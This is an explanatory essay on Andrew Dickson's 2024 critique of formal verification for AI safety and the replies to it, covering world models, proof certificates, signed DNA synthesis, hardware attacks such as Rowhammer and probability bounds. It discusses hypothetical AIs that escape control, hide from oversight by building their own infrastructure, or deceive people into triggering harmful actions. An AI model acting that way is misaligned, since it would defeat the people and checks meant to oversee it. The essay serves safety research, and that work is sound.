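# Replies to Andrew Dickson's Critique of Formal Verification for AI Safety

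## What was proposed and what Dickson objected to

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and critical software, mostly where a mistake would be very expensive. Around 2023, some AI researchers began to argue that it could keep very capable AI systems under control, with AI doing the laborious work of finding the proofs. Andrew Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 20 August 2024. He argued that proof would give no strong guarantees against the main dangers of AI in the near term.

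As an example of such a proof, suppose a machine has two motors, and running them in opposite directions at once would wreck it. The controller stores one number for each motor: −1 for backward, 0 for off, +1 for forward. Two of the nine possible combinations are forbidden, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The program starts with both motors off, takes one command at a time, and accepts a command to run a motor only if the other motor is not set to the opposite direction. The proof has two steps. First, the starting state is allowed. Second, every accepted command leads from an allowed state to another allowed state, because the program rejects any command that would lead to a forbidden one. So no sequence of commands, however long or malicious, reaches a forbidden state. Testing a million sequences could not establish this, because an untested sequence might still fail.

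A proof checker such as Lean, which is also a programming language for stating mathematics and designs, can confirm an argument like this mechanically. It checks a written record called a proof certificate, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. But the theorem is only about two numbers in memory. If an electrician crosses the wires on one motor, "forward" turns it backward, and the machine breaks even though the theorem is still true. One could add the wiring to the description and prove something about that too, then the motors, then the people nearby. Dickson and the defenders disagree mostly about how much the description can include.

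### Two proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker for the Metamath proof system takes only about 300 lines of Python. Humans therefore need to trust the checker and understand the specification, but they don't need to understand the AI, its code or even the proof. An untrusted AI can then supply software together with a proof that the software meets the specification. George Necula proposed this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, in a 1998 thesis.

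The paper extends this idea from software to machines. It proposes what its authors call provably compliant hardware, meaning devices that operate only when formally stated rules are met, such as a lock that opens only to the correct key or a GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI models) that executes only code carrying a valid proof. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network would discover an algorithm, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool turned a trained network's method of addition into Python. A proof in the verification language Dafny then established that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

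Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". An owner who wants an artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at roughly human level across tasks) that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should therefore run only versions that provably obey those requirements. The passage Dickson quotes at most length describes a bioterrorist attack in which a group uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and sends drones to spread it. They say provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage, because the AGI would release only designs proved safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without a safety proof.

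They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough, because an adversary, whether a person or an AI, may deliberately search for the cases in which a system fails. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. This argument is sound for the machine as described, but it doesn't cover a violation that runs through something the description left out, like the crossed wires above. They list the formal modelling of hardware and of tampering among their unsolved problems.

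*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious, although Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. It describes a family of proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, that combine three components to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system, or a single output, against the specification, relative to the world model.

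The formal definition adds that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, the world model should also be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and may include things that can't. For example, a model of a street might let each pedestrian move in any direction at up to four metres a second. Most of those movements will never occur, but a proof that the car avoids all of them holds for every pedestrian who stays within that speed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, as a set of possibilities that the verifier must cover in full, because an accurate and readable model of a person seems unattainable.

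They then grade each component by how much safety it would bring if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none; the specification holds in all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
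| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failure | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 gives a probability bound, which is a proved upper limit on the chance of a stated failure, given the world model. An ordinary proof is the special case where the bound is zero.

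The guarantee holds only "given the world model", and a footnote in the paper calculates how model error weakens it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps deserves confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. Over a thousand steps, that bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Tegmark and Omohundro write about what is provably impossible, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues describe a bound that depends on the model's accuracy. Dickson read the advocates as mostly promising failure rates of zero, a reading that some of the replies dispute.

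### Dickson's five limitations

Dickson first argues that proving a drone cannot crash, or a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox, would be worth a fortune even without new worries about AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, we should be able to name several, but we cannot. This is decent evidence about what was practical while human specialists had to write the proofs. It is weaker evidence about what will be practical if AI writes them, which the proposals in both papers depend on.

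Dickson argues that formal verification is fundamentally limited because proofs are about symbols, not the world. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on part of the landing system's design. Simulation follows particular runs, but PropCheck explores every state the design can reach, and it showed that the design had no bugs for any legal input. It could not guarantee that the hardware would be free of short circuits and defective transistors, or that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the total failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

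Dickson's other example is self-driving cars. They have had heavy investment and use formal methods, yet none ships with a proof that it will not crash, because the car's internal model of the road depends on noisy sensors and learned perception. Dickson quotes Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, on how hard it is to know even how many people and vehicles are around the car. Dickson concludes that, at best, we may get guarantees about rough approximations of behaviour over short periods. Such guarantees would not meet the advocates' own standard. Dalrymple and colleagues reject testing because an adversary may be better than the tester at finding dangerous inputs, and an adversary could similarly exploit the errors in an approximate model.

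Dickson next argues that the gravest threats are too complex to model. One example in the guaranteed safe AI paper is an AI that screens genetic sequences and verifies that the risk of harm from each stays below "a conservatively specified bound". Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, which has about two billion atoms and is far simpler than a human cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a year is about 26,000 times as long as the simulated period. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead when someone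 shows it out of context.

The evidence on cells is solid, but the objection depends heavily on the premise that full simulation is the only way to verify safety. Verifying that a machine will never make any harmful sequence requires a theory of harm, but much less is required if the machine only has to avoid the sequences on a list. Several of the replies rely on this difference.

Dickson's third limitation is that even a perfect model needs data on initial conditions, and those data are missing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Dickson complains that they propose no solution. That is slightly unfair, because they do suggest inference from observations, with cautious allowance for uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. They give no method,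 though, and Dickson is right that collecting such data is often the most expensive part of building a model.

The evidence is a map of human brain tissue that scientists at Google and elsewhere published in 2024. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and records roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 zettabytes. People had checked only hundreds of the mapped cells by hand. Viren Jain, who helped make the map, thought a map of an entire human brain was unlikely within the next few decades.

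These figures describe the science of 2024. Researchers have since simulated a minimal cell through a full cycle of growth and division and published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, but they are still far from simulating a whole human body in that detail or mapping a whole human brain.

Dickson's fourth limitation is that AI will help with proving, but not soon enough with modelling. Tegmark and Omohundro had pointed to a system from 2022 that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a Metamath collection, and AI provers have since gone far beyond that. Dickson expected this kind of progress, but he saw the bottleneck in the earlier work of writing the world model and the specification and gathering the data. He argued that expert humans have put millions of hours into those tasks and that an AGI is by definition about as good as an expert human, so even a very large number of AGIs might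 not be enough. In his view, the help would arrive with superintelligence, if at all, and by then it would be too late.

In support, Dickson quotes an admission by Tegmark and Omohundro that their strategy might work only once AGI exists. The quotation supports the objection less than Dickson suggests. In the original, Tegmark and Omohundro are worried about an AI that converts its own black-box knowledge into code, but Dickson's bracketed insertion extends the worry to "formal modeling" in general. The two immediately offer an alternative, in which a different AI examines the trained network from outside. With or without the quotation, the argument about expert hours depends on whether thousands of fast, tireless experts would merely add to the human total or change the pace of the work, and nobody had good evidence on that in 2024.

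Dickson's last limitation is that a proof cannot easily be matched to a particular machine. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will let parties who barely trust each other verify each other's systems, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible. Dickson replies that even if a DNA synthesiser came with a flawless proof, the buyer would still have to know that the device was the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. Checking this could mean taking the device apart with the full design documents in hand, and that kind of access creates its own security risks. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. Proofs about deployed systems would therefore need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which Dickson doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

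The advocates had already recognised the problem this objection raises. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a manufacturer hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rarely used instruction slowly charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. As remedies, they propose provably protected manufacturing, a record of where each part has been since it was made, and hardware built for easy inspection, and they present all three as research still to be done.

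### What Dickson still expected, and who replied

Dickson saw some uses for formal verification. He predicts that cars and drones will keep getting safer, partly by computing proofs in real time about their own approximate models of the road, and that this will help save thousands of lives a year. He also recommends tools like PropCheck for powerful AI systems, which may soon run power plants and water treatment works and should not fail because of a bug. For the most serious threats, he advises looking for other solutions.

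The post drew about 60 comments. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both papers, responded early and then posted a series of longer replies, saying that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions from them. Others joined on both sides. One self-described proponent of proof-carrying code still called the proposals wildly unrealistic, and another commenter gave examples from computer chip verification. On the Alignment Forum, a sister site that also carried the post, a commenter objected that Dickson had treated the two papers as if they made essentially the same proposal. The longest single defence came in January 2025 from Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

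## The first replies: can the physical world be modelled well enough?

Most of the exchange about modelling took place between 20 and 28 August 2024. Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points and accepted that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. He drew a different conclusion because he expected that within a decade attackers would become much more capable and AI would become much better at mathematics. He also expected the transition to be hard, possibly with great loss of life, because older systems not designed for verification would stay open to attack.

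Omohundro's main principle was that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. For example, a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed maximum number of rounds gets a program that provably stops. This avoids the halting problem, which critics of software verification often raise: no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Omohundro wanted to do the same with physical systems. This is harder because a programmer chooses every rule of a program, whereas an engineer chooses the shape of a bridge but not the wind or the chemistry of steel. Good design reduces how much of the world the proof has to describe, and Dickson's objections apply to whatever it must still describe.

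### Known laws and everyday materials

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that physics does, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity for weak gravity, accounts for everything in ordinary human experience. Experiments support the theory up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Omohundro added that each branch of engineering has its own models, which experiments and derivations connect to the fundamental laws.

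One commenter offered to bet, at high odds, that some everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. The commenter's better argument was that nobody can calculate what the fundamental theory implies for most everyday things. Physicists use different simplifications for optical fibre, friction and semiconductors, and they often choose them by looking at experiments. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. The commenter thought this gap between levels of description would doom formal verification. Another commenter, who sided with Omohundro on the physics, replied that physicists usually know what each simplification leaves out and can calculate more exactly if they need to.

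That second commenter still said they probably agreed with the sceptics about verification. A third pointed out that Carroll claims only that physicists understand one level of reality in one limited regime, and added that verification would depend on approximations in any case. This seems right, since an engineer proving something about a bridge starts from the measured strength of steel and needs to know how far off the measurement might be. Whether a proof's assumptions hold matters more than whether the known laws have exceptions. Cosmic rays came up as a possible exception, but a particle that flips a bit in a computer's memory breaks no law of physics, and it can still undermine a guarantee that assumes memory keeps its contents.

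### A bound without a simulation

Dickson's second limitation was that the gravest threats are too complex to model. He assumed that predicting harm means simulating everything involved. A commenter made a similar point about AI, arguing that even three bodies moving under gravity are hard to predict far ahead, and a neural network the size of a brain has vastly more parts. Omohundro answered that simulation is only one way to prove something about a system, and gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring.

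If the weight has mass m and is a distance x from its resting point, the spring pulls it back with a force proportional to x:

m d²x/dt² = −kx

Here k is the stiffness of the spring. The total energy is the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring, E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the velocity. Its rate of change is v(m dv/dt + kx), and the equation of motion makes the bracket zero, so E never changes. The energy of motion cannot be negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of 2 joules, the limit is √(4/100), or 0.2 metres. This shows, without calculating the weight's path, that it will always stay within 20 centimetres of its resting point.

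The example also bears on Dickson's third limitation, the missing data on initial conditions. The proof requires only an upper limit on the energy and a lower limit on the stiffness, not the weight's starting position, speed or mass. If engineers know the stiffness only to within 10%, the worst case is 90 newtons per metre and the bound grows to 21.1 centimetres. If the stiffness is exactly 100 but someone can push the weight and add up to half a joule, the bound is 22.4 centimetres. Rough data can therefore support a firm guarantee, as long as the limits are right.

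The commenter replied that such simplifications seem highly unlikely for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said engineers could constrain them and prove that they stay within those constraints. For example, nobody can say in advance how long a program will take to solve a hard logic puzzle, but an engineer can add a timer and a safe fallback so that the whole system has a provable time limit. Another commenter asked whether verification would still work if the only way to find out what an AI will do is to run it. Omohundro answered that infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI that arrives without a proof that it obeys the rules.

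The timer works because a clock measures time easily. There is no comparably easy way to measure whether a message will mislead its reader or whether a new virus will make people ill. The oscillator shows that Dickson was wrong to treat full simulation as the only way to get a guarantee. But a proof of this kind still needs a simple quantity to bound, and nobody in the exchange offered one for the threats Dickson considered most serious.

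### Design rules and a hostile designer

Dickson had said that we might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of behaviour, over short periods. Omohundro answered with the example of bridges. The world has five million or so, many have stood for centuries, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers design bridges using equations, tables of material properties and rules about structure, and they know the conditions in which these hold. Omohundro proposed writing the rules in Lean. One rule might be that no permitted load may stress any beam beyond 60% of its strength. An AI that designs bridges could then prove as a theorem that a particular design obeys the rules, and supply a proof certificate with the design.

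Bridges are a good counterexample to "short periods", because approximate models with generous safety margins have supported confidence in them for a very long time. But that confidence comes from the record of past bridges and from regular inspection, and proving that a design follows the rules doesn't make the rules more reliable.

A commenter objected that design rules work only because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. The commenter expected to be able to design, without trouble, a bridge that met modern standards and still fell down. An AI that wanted a collapse could search for designs that follow the rules but are unsafe. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had such a design, though nobody intended it to fail. It met the requirements for steady wind pressure that engineers used at the time, and a formal proof that it did so would have been correct, but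 in November 1940 a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour set its deck twisting until it broke.

Omohundro replied that he had meant the bridge argument only as a first step, which would reproduce today's level of safety while letting anyone check the proof without relying on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. He agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. Against them, he wanted proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of adversary, and he named a technique called branch and bound, which divides the possible actions into regions, calculates a worst case for each, discards the regions whose worst case is safe, and subdivides the rest.

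A simple beam shows how this works. Suppose a 20-metre beam rests on a support at each end, and an adversary may park a lorry weighing 400 kilonewtons (about 40 tonnes) anywhere on it. If the lorry acts at a single point x metres from the left end, the greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is 20 × x × (20 − x) kilonewton-metres. Suppose the beam can take 2,250. For a stretch running from a to b metres, a safe overestimate is 20 × b × (20 − a). From 0 to 4 metres this gives 1,600, so the whole stretch is safe. From 4 to 8 metres it gives 2,560, which is too high, but splitting the stretch in half gives 1,920 and 2,240, both safe. The stretches from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10 metres give 2,160 and 2,200. The other half of the beam is a mirror image. Six calculations therefore cover infinitely many parking places and show that the adversary cannot overload the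 beam from any of them.

The proof doesn't cover a second lorry, rusted steel or a crowd marching in step. Each could be added to the class of permitted actions, but someone has to think of it first. Omohundro's answer doesn't resolve this part of the commenter's objection. Branch and bound protects against an adversary better than any tester could, but only if the adversary's actions fall within the specified class.

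### What Gödel's theorem covers

Omohundro supported his answer with Gödel's completeness theorem, as he and Tegmark had in their paper. In a later comment, he argued from the theorem that the approach was not optional, because any system that is actually safe has a proof of its safety.

But the theorem guarantees a proof only of what holds in every model of the axioms, that is, in every situation where they are all true, and an actual system is only one such situation. Suppose the axioms put a beam's strength somewhere between 200 and 300 units, and the load on it will reach 250. The actual beam has a strength of 280, so it is safe. But a beam with a strength of 200 also fits the axioms, and it would break, so no proof of safety exists. If engineers measured the beam and added the result as an axiom, they would have a proof that depends on the measurement.

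A perfectly described program can be safe even if its safety can't be proved from a given set of axioms. For example, a program with unlimited time and memory might search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve will never open, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this can't be proved from those axioms. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a proof could check all their states one by one. This is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Omohundro accepted that proofs about complex systems can be very large, and this was one of his reasons for designing systems with verification in mind.

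So the theorem supports the claim that a proof of safety exists if a description is detailed enough to rule out every failure. It doesn't help us get such a description, which is what Dickson's first limitation was about.

### A ship, a chip and a collision warning

Omohundro cited the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore as an example of the harm poor safety engineering can do. In March 2024 a container ship, the *Dali*, lost power and struck one of the bridge's piers. The collapse killed six people and blocked the port for 11 weeks. Omohundro asked whether the bridge's designers could have protected the piers, and how well the ship's generators were designed.

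A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would not lose power. Such a proof is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro replied that proof cannot prevent physical failures, but it can put a limit on how likely they are, help to contain the damage and make it harder for attackers to cause them. He suggested an anchor that drops automatically when the ship's systems fail, and trustworthy records of each component's origin and maintenance.

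Another commenter listed five things that have to go right:

1. Engineers design a safe ship.
2. Managers approve the design without removing essential safety features.
3. Shipbuilders follow it.
4. The operator follows the manuals for running and maintaining the ship.
5. Nothing far outside normal experience happens during the ship's life.

Protecting every bridge from every cargo ship means repeating these steps for about 60,000 ships, and proof mainly helps with the first step, design. Suppose, for illustration, that each step goes badly wrong on one ship in 10,000. There would then be about 30 failures across the fleet, and perfect design would prevent only six of them. Omohundro agreed that this describes today's world, but he expected it to change once robots do most physical work and owners can check every machine against a detailed digital copy.

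The US National Transportation Safety Board's findings, reported in November 2025, largely support the commenter. A badly placed label had kept a signal wire from going fully into its terminal, and the loose connection tripped a breaker, causing the first blackout. A second followed because the crew was supplying the generators with fuel through a pump that did not restart automatically after a power cut. These were mistakes in installation and operation, and a digital copy of the ship would probably have shown the wire as connected.

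Still, a proof about the design could have done more than the commenter allowed. Designers could require that no single broken connection leave the ship without propulsion for more than a few seconds, and prove this for every connection on the diagram without having to foresee the label. The investigators also found that the bridge's owner had never run the standard calculation of the risk from ship collisions. When they ran it, the result was almost 30 times the accepted threshold. An ordinary estimate would have been enough to reveal the danger, so the accident is weak evidence that engineers need proofs.

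Computer chips ought to be much easier to model, because engineers build them to behave like the zeros and ones in the description. A commenter who knew the field described a 2023 case in which engineers proved that a circuit for dividing double-precision numbers was correct. Even after they split the problem into parts, the run took 7.5 hours. Testing every possible pair of 64-bit inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸ in all, would take around 10²² years at a billion pairs a second. But the commenter added that designers prove only small parts of a chip correct and rely on simulation for larger designs. Dickson welcomed the examples as a good illustration of how far current practice was from what the advocates proposed.

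Omohundro replied that the division proof had probably used brute-force search, which becomes unmanageable as circuits grow. He thought an AI with access to general mathematics could formalise the engineers' existing reasons for believing that the whole chip works. Another commenter pointed out that the 7.5 hours had to be spent only once. Engineers could run a hundred such proofs in parallel, and each could take the results of others as assumptions. These are reasonable grounds for expecting larger proofs about chips, whose designers define the interfaces between parts. They don't easily apply to Dickson's second limitation, because nobody designed the interfaces between the parts of a human body.

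The commenter on chips also suggested testing AI models more thoroughly, for example by checking that every artificial neuron has been both active and inactive at least once. Omohundro answered that testing can put a statistical limit on the failure rate when future inputs resemble the test inputs. A million random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about three inputs in a million cause one. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one that causes a failure.

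Omohundro himself supplied the best chip example for Dickson's side. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in nearby cells, and attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys. A proof about the zeros and ones would be valid, but the hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes. Omohundro proposed modelling the electrical effect formally and rewriting programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous patterns. That might well work, but only because researchers had already discovered the effect.

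The formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, is nearer to the kind of physical guarantee that Dickson doubted. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published it in 2015. They worked out the positions and speeds from which following a given instruction keeps two aircraft apart, and proved the result with a theorem prover. A commenter cited this as evidence that such verification was already mature, and said it had not spread beyond aerospace mainly because of cost and lack of awareness.

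This is a counterexample to the view that proofs can be only about software, because the theorem describes aircraft moving through the air. The proof was possible because two aircraft in open sky can be described with a few measurable numbers, whereas a busy street needs far more. But another commenter noted that the proof covered only part of the problem. It assumed that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults, and the researchers used simulation to investigate problems the proof had uncovered. They also found cases in which the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that conflicted with their safety theorem. Finding such conflicts is very useful, but it doesn't show that the system as built is safe. The guarantee applies to a simplified model of a brief encounter, which is close to the best Dickson had said we might get.

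The same commenter imagined an AI that follows a proved plan wherever a reliable model exists and moves cautiously between those plans. Someone would still have to decide when a model is reliable enough, and the commenter didn't think that decision could be proved correct. Omohundro accepted that engineers would probably have to combine proved components in unproved ways for some time. He added that every unproved part is a potential weakness, and that nobody should expose the public to a system without provable safety limits.

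## Are narrow or probabilistic guarantees worth having?

Some readers thought Omohundro was promising to prove that powerful AI systems would behave well. One commenter asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro answered that he wanted to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. That would require software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals and social mechanisms that nobody can manipulate. In a later comment, he wrote that formal methods might someday help to judge which DNA sequences are safe or to detect bad thoughts in neural networks, but that he was proposing easier applications.

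The commenter called this a potentially useful supplement to alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that suit people, but objected that an AI with bad goals could avoid the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own underground. Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs were a potentially huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that to be the most dangerous. He suggested sensors that provably report only specified events, so that rivals could watch for hidden AIs without spying on each other. He said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

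### Signed DNA sequences

Dickson argued that nobody could prove a new DNA sequence harmless without simulating a human body. Omohundro agreed that AI could not yet tell whether a sequence was harmful, but he thought a simpler control was overdue. Anyone could buy a DNA synthesiser for a few thousand dollars, and many had no controls on what they made. He proposed synthesisers that would make only sequences a governing body had approved with a digital signature.

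The governing body would keep a secret key and publish a matching public key. When its experts approve a sequence, it uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the sequence's letters. The synthesiser then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the sequence. Changing even one letter makes the check fail. The theorem to prove is that the machine never starts unless the check has succeeded, and proving it requires no biology. Securing the hardware is harder, because an owner might open the machine and bypass the check. Omohundro wanted sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, as an integral part of how the machine works.

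This proposal doesn't need a simulation because people judge what is harmful. If they approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be correct. The proof also doesn't cover machines already sold, or someone joining several approved, harmless pieces into a harmful whole. Regulators would still have to confirm that each machine matches the proved design, which was Dickson's fifth limitation. The proof also assumes that forging a signature is hard, which nobody has proved. Omohundro noted that cryptographers add assumptions like this to their axioms, and that a false axiom can invalidate every guarantee that depends on it.

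The idea predates the thread. Tegmark and Omohundro had already listed cryptographic signatures among the things secure hardware could check before a device acts. They had also written that easily specified properties, such as those in cybersecurity, could bring large safety gains before anyone knew how to specify "Don't harm humans". But in the same paper they describe an AI that would refuse to produce biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", which is a far stronger guarantee.

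The screening example from Dalrymple and colleagues is similarly ambitious. Its specification covers any sequence that someone could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and its world model is "The relationship between molecular structures and pathology". The system must also recognise and accept sequences that are good for human health. Another of their examples, a medical diagnosis agent, requires a model of the human body. They say their examples range from near-term applications to much more ambitious ones. Elsewhere they list synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier tasks. Dickson ignored that easier task, but he did not misread the ambitious goal, which is in both papers.

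Refusing certain pathogens is also a weaker safeguard than requiring signatures. A machine with a list of forbidden sequences has to recognise close variants too, since some may be just as dangerous. A stretch of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ in one place and about 4.5 million that differ in two. A machine that requires signatures refuses any sequence that nobody has approved, so harmless new sequences also have to wait for approval.

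### Unknown bugs in other people's software

The strongest objection to the narrower aim came from the commenter who supported proof-carrying code. They thought engineers could prove that a program has no buffer overflows, and might eventually prove that it always behaves as specified. Such proofs would protect the program against many attacks, but they would not show that it is harmless to everything else. The commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of ordinary-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a MySQL database server somewhere on the internet.

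Suppose a server accepts first names and surnames of up to 40 characters each, and later copies both into a space that holds 64. A program stores two 40-character names and then asks for the full name. All three requests follow the rules, but the copy is 16 characters too long and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. To prove that the program never causes this, its developers would have to know about that space, and about every similar mistake in every server the program might contact. They could instead prove that the program never affects anything outside itself, but such a program would be of little use. The commenter thought that proving a piece of DNA harmless was the same problem in a much less well understood setting, and invited anyone who knew of a technique to describe it.

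Nobody in the thread answered this directly, but Omohundro's focus on infrastructure suggests verifying the server instead. The theorem would be that every copy fits in its space, whatever requests arrive and whoever sends them. An attempt to prove this would fail at the 64-character space, and the engineers would find the bug. They would need only that server's code and wouldn't have to trust any program that contacts it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar on a large scale, using AI to work out what existing software is meant to do and write verified replacements. Because the AI would have to infer that purpose partly from buggy code, they also want it to consult the software's users.

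This is a good answer for software, but the original program remains as dangerous as before to every server that hasn't been verified. A correct server can also do harm, for example when a bank's computer carries out a valid instruction from a customer whom an AI has deceived. Omohundro's list of infrastructure included social mechanisms, which depend on people, and engineers cannot redesign people to make them easier to verify. They cannot redesign the human body either, so verifying the target doesn't help with a new virus.

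In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a commenter explained why a cautious world model would not solve the problem either. The model has to distinguish code that exploits an unknown flaw from safe code. If it can't, a cautious verifier has to treat all code as possibly dangerous, and nobody can run any of it.

### A failure rate of 0%

Dickson wrote that advocates mostly expected proofs that could "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Agustin Martinez Sune replied that this was not an accurate or fair account of the 2024 paper. The safety specification can itself include probabilities, so the approach promises a bound on the chance of failure, which need not be zero. A formal proof of that bound would be a very powerful verifier, but a procedure that calculates the bound and converges at a known rate would also count. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the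 2024 paper, also asks for systems that are "provably unlikely to take a harmful action" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro mention probability only near the end of their paper, in two of their research problems, while their main text describes an AI that never lies and never escapes. He agreed that the 2024 paper discusses probability quite a bit, but he thought its most interesting applications would still need certainty or something very close to it. He argued that people will try to misuse a DNA synthesiser and a single success could be catastrophic, so a guarantee that it makes a bioweapon only 10% or even 1% of the time is not very interesting. An AI trying to escape would likewise exploit any weakness. He asked for an example of a guarantee against an AI threat that was well short of 100% and still interesting.

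Simple arithmetic supports him on the larger figures. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one success is only about 0.1% after 1,000 attempts and reaches about 63% after a million. A million attempts is a lot for a machine that makes DNA but very few for a program that attacks websites. Part of the disagreement is therefore about wording, because for the DNA machine a proved bound of one in a million is both probabilistic, as Martinez Sune said, and very close to certainty, as Dickson required.

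However, it also matters where the probability comes from. A filter that wrongly accepts one in a million of all possible sequences gives little protection, because an adversary can search for those sequences. If a lock instead has a random code with a million possible values, the adversary's first guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success whatever it is, because the adversary doesn't control the random choice. Cryptographic keys work the same way with far more possible values. Someone who guesses at a random 128-bit key a trillion times a second for a billion years has roughly one chance in ten billion of finding it. A useful probability bound has to hold for every strategy open to the adversary, and a verifier that has covered only 99.9% of possible inputs doesn't provide such a bound.

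Nobody in the thread supplied the example that Dickson asked for, but inspection may be one. Suppose a treaty guarantees inspectors at least a 50% chance of detecting each attempt to hide a banned data centre, whatever the builder does. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row escape detection is at most 1 in 32. A country that would lose a great deal by being caught once might not try. The guarantee wouldn't help against an attack that would be catastrophic if it succeeded once, so the example doesn't refute Dickson's point about bioweapons.

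Dickson also argued that weak guarantees would not be much easier to get than strong ones. He thought proving with 50% confidence that an AGI will not escape would probably take nearly as much modelling as proving it with close to 100% confidence, because both would need very detailed simulations of the AI and the physical world. He again invited anyone to show him an alternative.

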